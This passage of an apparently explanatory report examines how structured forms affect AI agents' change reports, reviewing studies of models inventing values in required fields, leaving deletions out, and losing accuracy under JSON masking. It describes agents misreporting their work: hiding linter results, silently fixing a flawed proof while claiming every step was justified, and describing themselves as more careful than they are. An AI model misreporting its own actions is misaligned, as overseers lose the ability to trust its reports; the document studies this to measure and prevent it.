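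No other model changed nearly as much as GPT-5.5. Six of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in more than 90% of their prose answers, so their rates could rise by less than 10 percentage points with the form. The next largest rise was Gemma 4 e4B's, from 65% to 100%. Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but in this test the evidence for that comes mainly from GPT-5.5.

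The three exceptions are all Claude models, and two of them had low rates because they refused the format. Haiku wrote a prose explanation instead of filling in the fields in all 40 runs, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. Sonnet filled in the form and invented a reaction about as often there as in prose. A refusal is honest, but a program that expects JSON would treat it as a crash. In a change report, if the invoice agent refused the whole form because it couldn't name the deleted files, the reader would also lose the entries for the email and the sharing setting.

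Usman also tried instructing models not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With the required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 went from inventing every time to returning nulls every time, and Opus continued to resist inventing sentiment. These figures come from only ten runs per model. Still, developers shouldn't assume that adding "don't guess" to the prompt will work when fields are required.

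### Fixed choices and free text

In a second set of tests, the input was a customer support ticket whose call nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with an escape value and something in every form without one. This time Usman scored the fields separately, over 20 tickets:

| Required field | Kind of field | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Choice from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
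| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

The model described the customer as "frustrated" based on the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts, and wrote "no quote available" in the quotation field. A free-text field allows a disclaimer like this, but a fixed list allows one only if the developer included it as an option. Usman puts lists with a minimum length in the same category as fixed choices, but GPT-5.5 invented no complaints in 17 of the 20 tickets, so such lists seem less dangerous than fixed choices, at least for this model.

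Weaker models invented content even in free text. Usman describes typical outputs from small models that included a quotation nobody had written. The Claude models invented nothing about the customer in any format, although Sonnet had invented crowd reactions 90% of the time. Haiku and Sonnet declined to fill in the ticket form and replied in prose. Opus returned a small JSON object of its own design, which a program could still read, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason.

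For change reports, this suggests asking for file names and tool results in free text and using fixed choices only where the list can include "unknown". The drawback is that a free-text field that allows "no quote available" also allows vague entries such as "various files updated".

### Offering an escape value is not enough

GPT-5.5 always used the escape value when it had one. Opus used it in 91% of runs, Haiku in 42%, Gemma 4 26B in 40%, Sonnet in 10%, and the remaining eight models in 8% or less.

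Usman then gave five open-weight models the same task under constrained decoding, so that they couldn't refuse in prose. One version allowed "insufficient_evidence" as a value for sentiment and controversy, and null for the themes and quotation.

| Model | Invented, no escape value | Invented, with escape value | Escape used for sentiment, themes or quotation | Escape used for controversy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
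| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Across these 200 runs, no model used the escape value in any of the three fields that described the reaction. Two models used it for controversy, 12 times in all, so they were able to write it. Usman's explanation is that models use an escape value only where they can do so without giving up an answer. A simpler explanation may be that thousands of likes make "positive" an easy guess but are weaker evidence about controversy. All five models had also invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so they were poor at noticing that this information was missing, whatever the format.

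In the masking example given earlier, the model's most likely answer was "unknown", but the schema blocked it. GPT-5.5 behaved in much the same way. Adding one more permitted value solves the problem for such a model, but it did not help the five small models.

The study has one author, Usman, who invented the posts and tickets and used small samples. When all n runs give the same result, the lower end of Usman's 95% interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84). Forty out of 40 is therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 91%, 20 out of 20 with 84%, and 10 out of 10 with 72%. These limits don't undermine the contrast between 2% and 100%, but they make the smaller differences between models unreliable. Usman also ran the GPT and Claude models through their makers' command-line programs, which may add hidden instructions.

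### What if the agent has seen the answer?

PhantomFill's inputs never contain the answer, but an agent filling in a change report has usually seen it, because its tool calls and their results passed through its context. In Usman's control runs, where the tickets came with a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, 20 times out of 20. This suggests that having the answer in context matters a great deal, so agents should be most likely to invent entries when they report on something they can no longer see or never saw.

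An agent may invent entries during a long task if the software has shortened the conversation and removed details the form requires. Suppose the only remaining record of the deletions is "archived invoices, removed duplicates", but the form requires file names. The agent still knows how the company names its invoices, so it could write plausible names, which might belong to files that still exist.

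Another is a tool that returns too little. If the agent runs a clean-up tool that returns only "ok", it can't tell whether the tool removed three files or thirty. The basic schema given earlier makes this worse. It requires a whole number under "count" and doesn't permit null, so the agent has nowhere to put a disclaimer. A safer definition would be:

```json
"count": {
  "type": ["integer", "null"],
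  "description": "Number of items changed. Use null if no tool result shows it."
}
```

Work by subagents creates the same difficulty, since the main agent may have only a line such as "cleaned up the folder" to report from. An agent can also discard the evidence of its own work. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that ran a linter (a program that checks code for errors) and filtered the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms," which doesn't show whether the linter found any errors.

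An agent can also write a false entry when it has the evidence. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the flawed step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the flawed one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of it. An agent could make a similar mistake about its own actions. Deleting a file usually moves it to the trash, so an agent might report "moved to trash" even when the tool's result showed a permanent deletion.

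### Are false empty entries more common than inventions?

An empty list is always valid in the basic schema and takes almost no text. An agent that has lost track of its deletions would have to make up names to fill the list, but it could simply leave the list empty. False empty entries are therefore probably more common than invented ones, though this is an inference, since no experiment described here has counted both in a change report. PhantomFill couldn't have shown it, because its strictest form set a minimum length for the list.

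Some evidence supports the inference. In Rocchia's experiment, the model declared that nothing was open in 71 of the 100 logs with a missing result. Agents also seldom make such negative claims unprompted. Only 5.3% of the 20,641 claims examined in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* stated that the agent had not done something, or about one claim for every five reports. A form with five required lists produces a negative claim for every list left empty. A typical report would therefore contain several, which gives agents many more chances to be wrong, even if they are usually right.

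Research on extracting data from documents has found a similar pattern. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems that read business documents and fill in a schema. The researchers told the general-purpose models not to return an empty list when the document contained rows, but on long documents, systems still dropped whole records much more often than they misread them. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. On tables of over a thousand rows, every model that had to answer in one pass scored below 10%, while two coding agents, which could write programs to read the table, scored 78.9% and 87.8%. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first overall, but that doesn't affect this comparison. An agent with hundreds of changes to report may likewise do better if it compiles the list with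 a script.

Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to collect experimental results from articles about cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts from powder. On 20 articles that people also labelled by hand, the model reported 77 experiments, and 69 matched one of the 80 real ones. It missed 11, many of them because the results appeared only in a figure, which the model couldn't see. Many of the eight unmatched records were real measurements that the model had grouped wrongly or taken from a summary of older work. The evidence was missing, as in PhantomFill, but the model mostly left the results out, perhaps because nothing forced it to add a record.

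The database experiment by Kaya and colleagues is evidence against the inference, because few of its reports left out or denied the damage. The researchers had predicted that more than a quarter of damaging trials would end without a usable account of the damage, but only 23.3% did, and most of those had no report at all. Agents seem to report damage fairly reliably, even in prose, when it is central to the task.

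In a counterexample from PhantomFill, most models made up themes in the version with escape values, even though they could have set the list to null without penalty, possibly because the question implied that there was a reaction to describe. A field called "deleted" implies less strongly that there is something to report, and a description such as "list every file you deleted" implies it more strongly than "did you delete any files?"

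Zhang and colleagues write that in forms with many separate boxes, the typical error is to invent a value for a box that is really blank. A change report is a long list of small forms, so it may be prone to both failures, missing whole entries and containing invented counts and reasons in those that remain. Yang and colleagues describe something similar in prose reports, where the false part is often attached to real work. One agent really had created four to-do files but gave the wrong number of pending items.

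### Why entries become generic

An agent can write a generic entry, such as "removed duplicates", when it remembers the kind of change it made but not the details. It can also write one when it has all the details but the field is poorly defined.

Price and colleagues' schema had 144 fields, including catch-all fields such as "Powder Morphology Other" and "Additional Manufacturing Process Description". The model often filled these with summaries of what it had already entered in other fields, while people usually left them empty when they had nothing new to add. Price and colleagues list this excess text as a frequent source of disagreement between the model and the human labels.

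The "other" field in the basic schema can lead to the same behaviour. After listing 40 moves under "modified", the invoice agent might add "organised the finance archive" under "other". A reader would have to work out whether that was an additional change, and a program that adds up the counts would count the same work twice. The field's description should include an instruction to leave the list empty if every change already appears elsewhere.

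### How to score a blank

A blank can mean several things, so a developer has to score blanks properly to learn which of these failures a form produces. Researchers who study document extraction have worked out rules for scoring blanks. Two unrelated benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, use different rules.

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, distinguish a field with a value, a field set to null, and a field missing from the output. If the document contains a value and the field is missing, they count an omission. If the correct answer is null and the model supplies a value, they count a hallucination. They count these separately because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination adds false information. For lists, they match the model's items to the correct ones, then count the items it missed and the spurious ones it added.

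Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as null. An invented value in a field that should be blank lowers both precision (the share of reported values that are right) and recall (the share of true values that the model reported), while a correct null earns credit. In lists, a dropped record lowers only recall and an extra record lowers only precision.

Applied to the three deleted invoices, with one entry per file, that approach gives:

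| "Deleted" field in the report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All three files | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Two of the three files | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| All three, plus INV-9999.pdf | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| "Some duplicate files removed" | 0/1 | 0/3 |
| Empty list | Nothing to score | 0/3 |

Precision alone would therefore never reveal a false empty entry. The generic entry also scores worse than the empty list, although it is more useful to the reader, so generic entries need a separate count.

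Zhang and colleagues give no credit for an empty list that is correct. That makes sense for documents full of records, but in a change report most empty lists will probably be correct, and the reader needs to know how far to trust them. A direct measure would be:

false empty rate = (empty fields where the agent made such a change) ÷ (all empty fields)

Neither benchmark distinguishes "there is nothing" from "I don't know". The two answers are nearly the same for a model that has the whole document, but very different for an agent that has lost part of its record. "Unknown" should therefore count as neither correct nor false, and the developer should track how often it appears, because an agent could avoid every error by always answering "unknown", which would make its reports useless.

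### Placeholders that look like answers

Some instructions tell models to fill the gaps. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a benchmark from Apple, asked models to extract information from images into JSON. Their prompt includes detailed rules for required fields whose value the image doesn't show. The model should use the schema's own default if there is one, and otherwise a placeholder that depends on the type of field. The same prompt tells the model never to hallucinate values. The two rules are compatible as long as everyone who reads the output knows the placeholders, but the placeholders would be risky in a change report:

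| Type of field | Placeholder | How it would look in a change report |
|---|---|---|
| Text | # | Obviously blank |
| Number | 0 | "0 files deleted" |
| True or false | false | "No notification sent" |
| Date | 1970-01-01 | Strange to most readers, familiar to programmers |
| Fixed list | The first value | A normal answer |
| List with a minimum length | That many placeholder items | Changes that never happened |

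The "#" is harmless because nobody would mistake it for a file name, but a zero or a "false" looks like a real answer. If the schema sets a minimum, the number becomes the lowest permitted value, so a count that must be at least 1 would be filled in as 1 even if nothing had changed.

Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when generating reference answers and testing models, and they used the same process to build 114,000 training examples. A model trained on such data might also apply these rules to other forms, though they didn't test that.

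A model that follows the rule about fixed lists and can't tell whether it deleted anything would write "none", because the status field proposed earlier for deletions lists "none" before "unknown". Putting "unknown" first has no downside and makes the placeholder accurate. It would also help to define each value, for example by stating that an agent can write "none" only after checking its tool calls.

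### Multiple-choice questions about conduct

Even when a fixed list contains the right answer, a model may instead choose an option that describes good behaviour. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models report about their habits with what they do. Agents carried out 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and a language model classified each agent's behaviour on 23 dimensions, such as when it asks questions and how it corrects itself. Then 14 of the models answered a multiple-choice question on each dimension ten times. They were instructed to report their typical rather than ideal behaviour and to return only the letter of the chosen option in a JSON object.

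One question was about how the assistant revises its work after a user points out a problem. Models chose to name and correct their own mistake in 96.4% of answers, but in the tasks they did so in 22.9% of the cases where the question applied. This was the most common answer for all 14 models, though tied with another option for one of them, and the most common behaviour for only one model.

Across all 23 dimensions, a model's usual answer matched its usual behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choices. The answers matched the other models' behaviour almost as often (48.7%), so on average a model's description of itself was barely specific to that model.

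Song and colleagues are cautious about explaining the answers by their desirability, because they thought of that explanation only after seeing the results and some answers were unflattering. Models reported in 75.7% of responses that they show no check of their first result, but they showed none in only 59.6% of cases. The questions were also about general habits, and the models had no record of a task to consult, so their answers are poor evidence about whether an agent can list the files it has just deleted.

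They apply more directly to fields that ask how the agent behaved, such as "duplicate_check" in the first JSON example. An agent that deleted three invoices based on their names might choose "compared contents" because a careful assistant would have compared them. Free text gives the agent more room to be specific, and asking for the tool call that made the comparison would make a false answer harder to write.

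### Testing a form before relying on it

Sonnet's results, with 90% invention on one form and none on another, show how little a model's honesty on one form may reveal about the next. Usman therefore recommends measuring two rates for each model and kind of form. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of forms without an escape value in which the model invents an answer. The escape utilization rate is the share of forms with one in which it doesn't. A developer could adapt the method to change reports by preparing three versions of the same task:

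| Version of the invoice task | Correct "deleted" field | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes three files, and the log shows their names | The three names | False empty or generic entries despite the evidence |
| The agent runs a clean-up tool that returns only "ok" | "Unknown" | Invention, or "none" used as a guess |
| The agent deletes nothing | "None" | Invention, or needless use of "unknown" |

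The number of runs also matters. If a model makes no mistakes in n runs, the upper end of Usman's interval is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84). After 40 clean runs, the model's error rate could still be as high as about 9%, and it takes 381 clean runs to bring the upper end below 1%.

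## Does the format itself make the content worse?

Most of the invented entries described so far appeared where a form required information that wasn't available to the model. A fixed format could also make a model reason or write less well even when it has all the information it needs. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2024. Most of their tests use mathematics and logic problems, where wrong answers are easy to count.

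### The dispute over JSON mode

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had five models answer the same questions in ordinary prose, in JSON by instruction, and in JSON mode, where the provider's software ensures valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the restrictions became stricter.

The order of the fields explained some of the loss. When asked to join the last letters of four names in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. On school mathematics, the same model scored 74.7% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 49.3% when it also specified the fields. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, perhaps because the format kept it to the permitted answers.

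*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024) was a reply from .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding and so had an interest in the outcome. It pointed out that the prompts weren't equivalent. In the letter task, the prose prompt described the expected form of the answer, while the JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields.

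Kurt reran the task on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the JSON fields and a matching example. Accuracy was 73% without masking and 77% with it. The difference is about six answers in 150 and could easily be chance. The original chart, by contrast, had shown JSON mode below 10%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) later found more flaws in the original prompts, including worked examples that didn't match the questions.

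Kurt also showed that the way researchers extract answers from free text can change a score substantially. For one set of recorded prose answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer structured outputs, which enforce a full schema. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with prose on school mathematics, 1.1 points lower on tracking shuffled objects and 3.0 points higher on the letter task. The large losses didn't appear in this test, which is the closest to how developers enforce a form today.

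### The instruction or the mask?

Developers usually enforce a format by asking for it in the prompt and having the software mask any token that would break it. Kurt's rerun changed only the masking, while the original comparison also changed the prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately.

They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting documents). The six open-weight models gave 144 comparisons between formatted and free-form answers, half with masking and half without. Accuracy with the format was significantly worse in 72, significantly better in 4 and not significantly different in 68. If formats had no effect, about seven of the 144 comparisons would still be significant by chance, split between better and worse, so the four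 improvements are weak evidence that formats help.

Most of the accuracy loss came from the instruction to use the format. Under the prompt with both the grammar and worked examples, 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt asked for the format without any masking. Only three showed it with masking alone. On average, the instruction lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and masking lowered it by a further 1.6.

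About 71% of the formatted answers were also shorter than the same model's free-form answer to the same question. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the answer much shorter or much longer.

Without masking, three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy, and their average rose slightly. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Masking did not harm the newer models in JSON, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML. It would write a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution, which is like writing "various files updated" in a change report. This is a good reason to use JSON for such reports, since the model had probably been trained more on JSON than on XML.

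*The Format Tax* also had a scoring problem, which the researchers found and reduced. When they replaced a program that extracted mathematical answers with a judging model, the average loss in mathematics fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points. About a third of the apparent loss had come from correct answers that the program failed to extract.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. It compares free-form answers, a request for JSON and enforced JSON on 200 school mathematics problems, with five runs of each:

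| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models and lowered the third's score by 3.4 points, while masking lowered Llama's by another 25.3. Results from three small models on one easy task don't overturn the broader study, but they show that a developer can't assume masking is harmless for a particular model. In an early run, Qwen3-8B's long reasoning hit the length limit before it could answer, which produced an apparent 27-point format effect.

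### What happened to writing

An agent that reports on its work mostly has to describe things, so the most relevant test in *The Format Tax* is the one on writing. The models completed 500 open-ended writing tasks, either freely or as LaTeX documents, and a judging model scored the quality. In a third version, the model wrote freely first and converted its text to LaTeX in a separate step. These are the results for four of the five models in that test:

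| Model | Free-form score | Written directly in LaTeX | Written first, then converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 61.7 | −4.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | −6.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | −13.7 | −6.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 | −6.8 | −4.2 |

To check whether the LaTeX commands had lowered the scores, Lee and colleagues removed them and had the judge score the remaining text. The scores changed little for most models, which suggests that the writing itself was worse. The test used no masking, so the instruction alone was enough to cause the drop in quality.

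Letting the models think before they answered nearly removed the loss on the reasoning tasks, but it didn't help with writing, where Qwen3-32B lost 8.4 points with thinking and 6.8 without. An agent's hidden reasoning may therefore not protect the quality of its report.

The result doesn't show that a form makes reports less accurate. The judge scored writing quality, and a well-written report can still leave out deleted files. Writing a full LaTeX document is also a different task from listing file names. In a change report, a loss in writing quality would matter mainly in the free-text fields, such as the reason for each change.

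### Small models and large forms

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a format worsens a model's answers depends on how much ability the model has to spare. Fan gave four models 100 hard mathematics problems. In the JSON version, the model had to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach, show and verify each step, and give the answer. In the delayed version, the model reasoned freely and then put its solution into JSON.

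| Model | Free reasoning | JSON from the start | Reasoning first, JSON second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Delaying the JSON recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. JSON made no significant difference on school mathematics, which was easy for all four models.

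The JSON prompt was much longer than the prompt for free reasoning, and the extra length alone could have caused the losses. As a control, Fan asked for the same detailed analysis in prose. In that batch, Haiku scored 88.7% with the short prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON, so most of the loss came from the format.

Much of Haiku's loss, however, came from running out of tokens. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of its JSON answers, and raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so something else must have caused its loss. Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the reasoning. That fits the results, but Fan couldn't look inside these models to test it.

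The size of the form also helps explain why *The Format Tax* found no loss for the same Haiku model. That study allowed 8,192 tokens and used simple forms with little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. Haiku scored 90.3% when Fan gave it a similarly small form, 86.0% with free reasoning, and 55.3% with the full form.

The claim that strong models are unaffected by the format is less secure. When Fan later repeated the full form with Sonnet, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. That may be right, but a real agent would rely on the same kind of service. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored lower with JSON (91.0%) than with free reasoning (96.2%) on 133 competition problems, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

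#### A forced function call

The most dramatic result involves function calls (also known as tool calls), which developers also use for change reports. When Fan made GPT-4o mini submit its answer through a function call, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model wrote only the call's arguments, so it had nowhere to work out the answer. When it could reason in one turn and submit in the next, it scored 59%.

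If the software forces an agent to call a report tool as soon as the work is done, a model without hidden reasoning has to fill in the fields straight away. If the agent can first go back over its tool calls in text, the process is much closer to the two-turn version. A very short form can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the JSON had room only for the answer, and adding one field for reasoning brought it back to 58.7%.

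The status-first design proposed earlier for the "deleted" field has the same weakness, because it makes the model choose "some", "none" or "unknown" before it lists any files. The design works well for the program that reads the report, but the model must review its deletions before it starts filling in the form.

### When masking can't lower accuracy

As mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema permits that answer and the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. If P is the answer's probability without masking, and Z₁ to Zₙ are the totals by which the software divides at each of its n tokens, then

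P(masked) = P ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Z is at most 1, so masking can't lower P. For example, if the three tokens of a correct answer have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, P is 0.36. If the probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 1, 0.9 and 0.8 at the three steps, the product of the Zs is 0.72, and masking raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 0.50.

The researchers had models reason freely, then gave the same reasoning to a second model, which extracted the answer with or without masking. On the letter task, masking raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% when Qwen3-1.7B had done the reasoning and from 86.8% to 89.9% when Qwen3.5-9B had. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that limited the possible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters. Rules that only enforced the JSON layout helped less.

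The proof doesn't apply when the mask also affects the reasoning. A mask might block a useful line of thought or force a poor one, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it could then either help or hurt. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally improved, but Qwen3.5-4B did 6.6% worse on competition mathematics. Llama's 25.3-point loss may also have occurred because the mask changed how it worked through the problems, in which case the loss doesn't contradict the proof.

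#### When the form excludes the truth

If the schema blocks even one token that the correct answer needs, the model has zero probability of producing that answer, however well it reasons.

In a change report, a closed list without "unknown" does this when the agent lacks the information to fill in a field. In the earlier masking example, such a list would reduce the chance of the correct answer, "unknown", from 60% to zero.

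Other rules can make a correct entry impossible in ways that are harder to notice. A developer might require the name of every deleted invoice to consist of "INV-", four digits and ".pdf", to prevent vague entries. But the deleted duplicate was called "INV-0417 (1).pdf", so the software would block the space after "INV-0417" and allow only ".pdf". The report would then list INV-0417.pdf, the invoice that the agent kept. A reader who looked it up would find it in the archive and might conclude that nothing was missing.

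The rules that help most can therefore also do the most harm. Requiring four letters improves accuracy in a puzzle whose answer always has four letters, but the developer of a change report seldom knows that much about the answer in advance. It is safer to enforce only the layout and have a separate program flag unusual names afterwards without changing them.

### Correcting the distortion from masking

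Masking one token at a time can also distort the odds between permitted answers, as described earlier. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model writes five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar permits 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. All 17 are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But both digits are permitted at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

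Grammar-aligned decoding tries to restore the model's own odds among the permitted answers. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, it multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a valid output. Only one of 16 continuations is valid after a first 0, but all 16 are valid after a first 1. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1, which gives the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

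The same correction would fix the earlier example, in which masking raised "none" from 0.10 to 0.70 because it shared its first token, "no", with the forbidden "not checked". After "no", the model would finish with a permitted answer only one time in seven. Multiplying the probability of "no" by 1/7 reduces it from 0.70 to 0.10. After rescaling, "none" and "some" get the correct probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75.

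Calculating these chances exactly is impractical for long outputs, so a method called ASAp estimates them by trial and error. It lets the model generate an output, and if the output is invalid, it removes that output's probability and tries again. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp becomes slow when a model can go wrong in many ways, because it has to discover each error separately.

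Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict whether an output will be valid, using 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar. In their tests, their method took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp. It also brought the probabilities much closer to the language model's own. They tested it on logical formulas and database queries, so its value for JSON reports is unknown.

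This correction would probably help little in a change report. *The Format Tax* suggests that masking causes only a small part of the loss for most models. Grammar-aligned decoding also can't restore an answer that the schema forbids. In the example above, it makes "some" more likely than "none", but the model's first choice was "not checked", which the schema doesn't allow.

### When the form stops the agent from looking

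In the mathematics tests, the question contained everything the model needed. But an agent may have to look something up before reporting, such as which files are in a folder, and enforcing a fixed format can prevent that. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) tested models on business research tasks that required a tool such as web search. Several open-weight models used their tools normally until the researchers also enforced a JSON schema. The models then stopped calling tools but still returned valid JSON.

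The cause was the kind of blocked tool call described earlier, in which the schema rules out the call's first character. Instead of making the call, GPT-OSS-20B mainly returned empty lists of recommendations and findings, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled in a company's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Some outputs stated that a search was necessary, although the model couldn't run one. The researchers ran each model only five times per condition, so the study can't show how common each response is.

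A developer could blame false empty entries and invented ones on a careless model, when the software had prevented the model from checking. Li and colleagues propose letting the agent use its tools without a schema, then enforcing the schema in a second pass that only writes the answer. This restored the tool calls and kept the JSON valid.

### Account first, form second

A model should work out what it has to report before it fills in the form. This finding carries over most safely to change reports, and it holds whether the instruction or the mask causes the loss. Tam and colleagues found that, for most models, answers written in prose and then converted were nearly as accurate as the prose itself. In *The Format Tax*, writing first and converting afterwards significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. It also recovered part of the loss in writing quality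 for every model in the table above.

The account shouldn't be the summary that the agent writes for the user, because whatever the summary leaves out will probably be missing from the form too, as in Rocchia's experiment. The agent needs a working account based on its tool calls, which the developer could request like this:

> Go through your tool calls in order. For each one that may have changed something, write what changed and which result shows it. If you can't tell, write that.

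The agent then fills in the form from this account and writes the user's summary last. No one appears to have tested this exact sequence. It roughly doubles the work of writing the report, but the extra work is small compared with a task that took hundreds of tool calls.

The conversion needs checking too. In one version of the logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 36.3 points when it converted its free-form answers into LaTeX using a grammar without examples, but didn't fall when it used examples without a grammar. A developer should therefore keep the working account, so that a reviewer can check whether the conversion dropped any items.

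The sizes of the losses carry over much less well to change reports. A mathematics problem requires the model to derive something new, whereas a change report requires it to remember or find what it did. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction tasks. Agents built on today's strongest models may lose even less, because the newer closed models lost little. But reconstructing hundreds of steps from a shortened conversation may be hard even for a strong model, and Fan found the largest losses on tasks that were hard for the model. A form with five lists and several fields per entry is also larger than most of the forms in these tests.

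None of these studies measured whether a format makes an agent omit a deletion or report an email it never sent. A direct test would stop an agent at the end of a long task and copy its state, so that every report started from the same conversation. One copy would fill in the form immediately, another would first write the summary for the user, and a third would first review its tool calls. If the third copy's form listed more of the real changes without adding false ones, the advice from mathematics would hold for reporting too.

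## How can the entries be checked against what happened?

To count real and false entries, a developer has to compare the report with a second list of changes that doesn't come from the agent. That list can come from a state diff, the execution log or both. The developer can then calculate precision (the share of reported items that are real) and recall (the share of real items that the report lists) for each category.

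Suppose the invoice agent reports 3 items created (one of them invented), 40 modified, none deleted and 1 sent:

| Category | Reported | Real | In both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Modified | 40 | 41 | 40 | 100% | 98% |
| Deleted | 0 | 3 | 0 | Nothing to score | 0% |
| Sent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| **All** | **44** | **47** | **43** | **98%** | **91%** |

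The report leaves out every deletion, but its overall recall is still 91% because routine moves make up most of the total. If the agent had moved 400 invoices instead of 40, overall recall would have been 99% with the same three deletions missing from the report. A developer therefore has to score each category separately.

Category scores can still hide a serious omission. The report scores 98% for "modified", but the one missing item is the Finance folder that the agent opened to anyone with the link. Weighting the items by harm makes such an omission visible in the score. If each deletion or change of sharing counts for 10 points, each message for 5 and everything else for 1, the real changes are worth 87 points and the report covers 47 of them, so weighted recall is 54%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the weighted score should be reported alongside the category scores.

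The comparison also needs a rule for what counts as a match. If an entry reads "move to trash" but the agent deleted the file permanently, the entry should count as wrong, because the user would look in the trash and not find the file. Before counting matches, the software has to expand grouped entries such as "40 invoice files" into individual files.

### Comparing a database before and after

AgentRelBench, which Khurdi released in August 2026, uses a state diff to measure the damage that agents do to business databases. No language model takes part in the measurement, which works like this:

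1. Load a fresh copy of the database for each run and save its contents.
2. Let the agent work, then save the contents again.
3. Ignore columns that change by themselves, such as timestamps.
4. Match the rows of the two copies by primary key (the value that identifies each row) and list the rows added, removed and modified.
5. Take away the changes that the task allowed. Whatever remains counts as damage.

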